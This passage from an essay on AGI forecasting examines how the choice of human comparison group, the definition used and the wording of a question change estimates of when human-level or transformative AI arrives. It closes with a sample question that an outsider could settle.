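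Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has come close to this in his forecasts. In a company podcast in December 2025, he distinguished "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that people typically can, from "full AGI", which can also match exceptional people. He expected full AGI some years after minimal AGI. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that he had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. But he is one forecaster, and his two milestones differ in the tasks required as well as the people used for comparison, because typical people don't devise new theories in physics.

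METR's measurements allow a rough estimate for programmers. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve problems in its software as the people who maintained it. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, and forecasters measure length by the maintainers' time instead of the contractors'. A machine must then handle tasks that take a contractor *k* times as long, which delays the date by

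delay = doubling time × log₂(*k*)

If *k* is between 5 and 18, the machine needs 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings. That adds about 14 to 25 months if the doubling time is six months, or about five to eight years if it is two years.

The speed of AI progress is also disputed. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these forecasts extrapolate from tidy benchmark tasks. He argues, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work, that AI completes much shorter tasks there, and that the length of those tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the choice between contractor and maintainer shifts the forecast by more years.

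This calculation covers two groups of skilled programmers and can't be extended to the median adult.

### Has AGI already arrived?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of reaching AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test.

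Huang had suggested one in March 2024, when he told reporters that AGI would arrive within five years if it meant a set of tests on which a program did perhaps 8% better than most people. "Most people" is an easy standard for a bar exam or an advanced mathematics exam, since most people would fail both. Astra would meet Huang's standard on many such tests. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

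Astra probably meets Turing's standard too, although AGI Society bases this on results from earlier GPT models. Those models needed instructions to play a human character, and they faced interrogators from 2025. Astra also beat the human baseline on ARC Prize's puzzle games, with help from OpenAI's memory features.

Astra clearly fails the AI Impacts definition, because "every task" includes fitting a kitchen and bathing a patient, which a language model without a body can't do. It also fails Nilsson's employment test. It makes no difference which people are meant in these cases, because almost any worker would outperform Astra.

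On other tasks, the result depends on which humans are chosen for comparison. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of jobs that people do by typing commands into a computer, and OpenAI reports that Astra completes 57.9% of them. Most adults have never used a command line, so Astra would easily outperform the median adult. An experienced system administrator with enough time could presumably do most of the jobs, and might well outperform Astra. Morris and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by comparing machines only with adults who have the relevant skill.

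Astra appears not to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. OpenAI reports that the system completes 41.4% of AutomationBench, so it is unlikely to outperform top professionals on 90% of the tasks in every office job. Good results in mathematics and programming wouldn't be enough to meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which also requires a near-perfect score for storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored zero. It is unclear whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, because the charter doesn't specify which people or what mix of work it means.

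The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and said that a system that could do eight would provide strong evidence of generality. Some tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film, but three require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. The other seven aren't enough to pass, so a system would have to produce prize-worthy work, which hardly any human could do.

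Researchers disagree about whether AI of Astra's generation counts as AGI, even when they are given the same definition. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives the definition of AGI as a system that does a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Of those polled, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The sample is too small to represent the field. The phrase "well-trained human" is also vague, so one researcher may have imagined a good graduate in any subject and another a specialist in each.

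### Does vagueness matter from far away?

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared talk of AGI to driving towards the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know whether the destination is San Francisco or San Jose, because the road is the same for almost the whole journey. On this view, people need a precise definition of AGI only when they get close to it.

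This works if the possible destinations are close together compared with the distance still to travel. San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart and nearly 3,000 miles from New York. The AI Impacts dates are too far apart for this. In December 2024, researchers estimated that machines able to do every task were 18 years away and machines able to do every occupation were 74 years away. A government planning pensions or university places would make different decisions in the two cases.

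Irving's comparison is partly defensible here. If the two questions describe the same event, the destinations are close together and only the researchers' estimates are far apart. A better definition wouldn't have changed the length of the road. But people who rely on the forecasts have only the estimates, and these differ by decades.

A vague definition of AGI is harmless for some decisions. Somebody who thinks AGI may arrive in 2030 or 2045 can support more safety research without settling which office workers it has to outperform. But a contract that changes when a company reaches AGI needs a more precise definition, because the parties have to know on a given day whether the change has taken effect.

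The same is true of anyone who grades predictions. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions for the following year, ending with "AGI 2027". The report grades its earlier predictions each autumn, and it counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. It says that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. Lee objects that "AGI 2027" has no conditions to meet. The prediction had already come true by Huang's standard when Benaich published it, but it will probably be wrong by the Forecasting Research Institute's.

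### Forecasting effects instead

Some forecasters avoid the human comparison by asking what AI will do to the world. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI wouldn't have to match people at everything. A machine that was hopeless at recognising faces or telling jokes might still speed up scientific research enough to change the economy. Conversely, a machine that matched people at everything but cost a billion dollars a year to run might change very little.

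Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made the idea more measurable in a 2020 draft report. She considered AI transformative if it could raise the world's economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, a roughly tenfold increase like that of the industrial revolution. The economy doubles in 23 years at 3% growth and in less than three years at 30%.

This standard depends on when somebody sets it, but not on which humans a machine outperforms. If the economy grew by 0.3% a year in 1750, a forecaster then who defined "transformative" as a tenfold increase in the growth rate would have required 3%, which the world has often exceeded since without AI. The same definition requires 30% today.

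Past economic transitions can also be measured in different ways. Farming spread over thousands of years, and many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them, judging by their skeletons. In Britain, the industrial revolution took several generations, and income per person grew by well under 1% a year in its first decades. Someone who expects a comparable transition might therefore mean faster growth, better living standards, more people or a new way of life, and these can happen centuries apart.

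AI's effects also depend on how people decide to use it. If governments banned an AI system that could have raised growth to 30%, it wouldn't have been transformative in Karnofsky's sense, even though its abilities would have been the same. Cotra partly avoided this problem by asking about the impact AI would have if people used it wherever it was profitable.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. The panel's median date for AGI is ten years later, so the experts seem to expect large effects from machines that are still below human level by the institute's definition. The comparison is rough because the panel answered the two questions a year apart.

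### Writing a question that can be settled

A question can be hard to answer and to settle even without a comparison to humans. Experts in the same 2025 survey estimated how likely AI was to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. He had produced the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed its main independent checks within a week, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not yet accepted it. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI solved the problem would need to agree on how to credit work that a person and a machine do together, and on who decides whether a proof is correct.

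Asking a panel to decide creates its own confusion. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the institute's panel, describes how the institute corrected one result. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, which the institute had reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. The two can be very different. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

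A question about human-level AI that an outsider could settle might read as follows:

> Will a single AI system match or beat the median American professional of 2027 on at least 900 of 1,000 tasks before 1 January 2041? In 2027, an independent auditor picks the tasks at random from the non-physical work that Americans do for pay, weighting each occupation by its total wages, and keeps them secret. Twenty people with at least five years' experience in the occupation do each task under supervision that year, with their usual software but without generative AI. Judges rank the results, and the auditor keeps the tenth best. The AI system gets the same files and software but no human help. Three professionals compare its work with the stored result without knowing which is which, and the majority decides. The system's total running cost may not exceed the median pay for the same tasks in 2027,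 adjusted for inflation.

The clause specifies the people, the date, the tasks, the tools and the cost, but collecting the human results would be expensive. If each task took seven hours, as in GDPval, and the professionals earned $50 an hour, their pay alone would be $7 million. The auditor would also have to find people willing to work without AI, who may not be typical of their professions.

The question leaves out much of what people can do, including cooking, nursing, construction, raising children and most work that depends on talking to a client. It also excludes every job created after 2027. A machine could pass while failing every task in a few occupations, provided those occupations together paid less than a tenth of all wages. It could also pass without being able to learn anything new, if its makers had trained it thoroughly on similar work.

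Judges in 2040 may have different tastes from judges in 2027, but they would at least apply the same tastes to both pieces of work.
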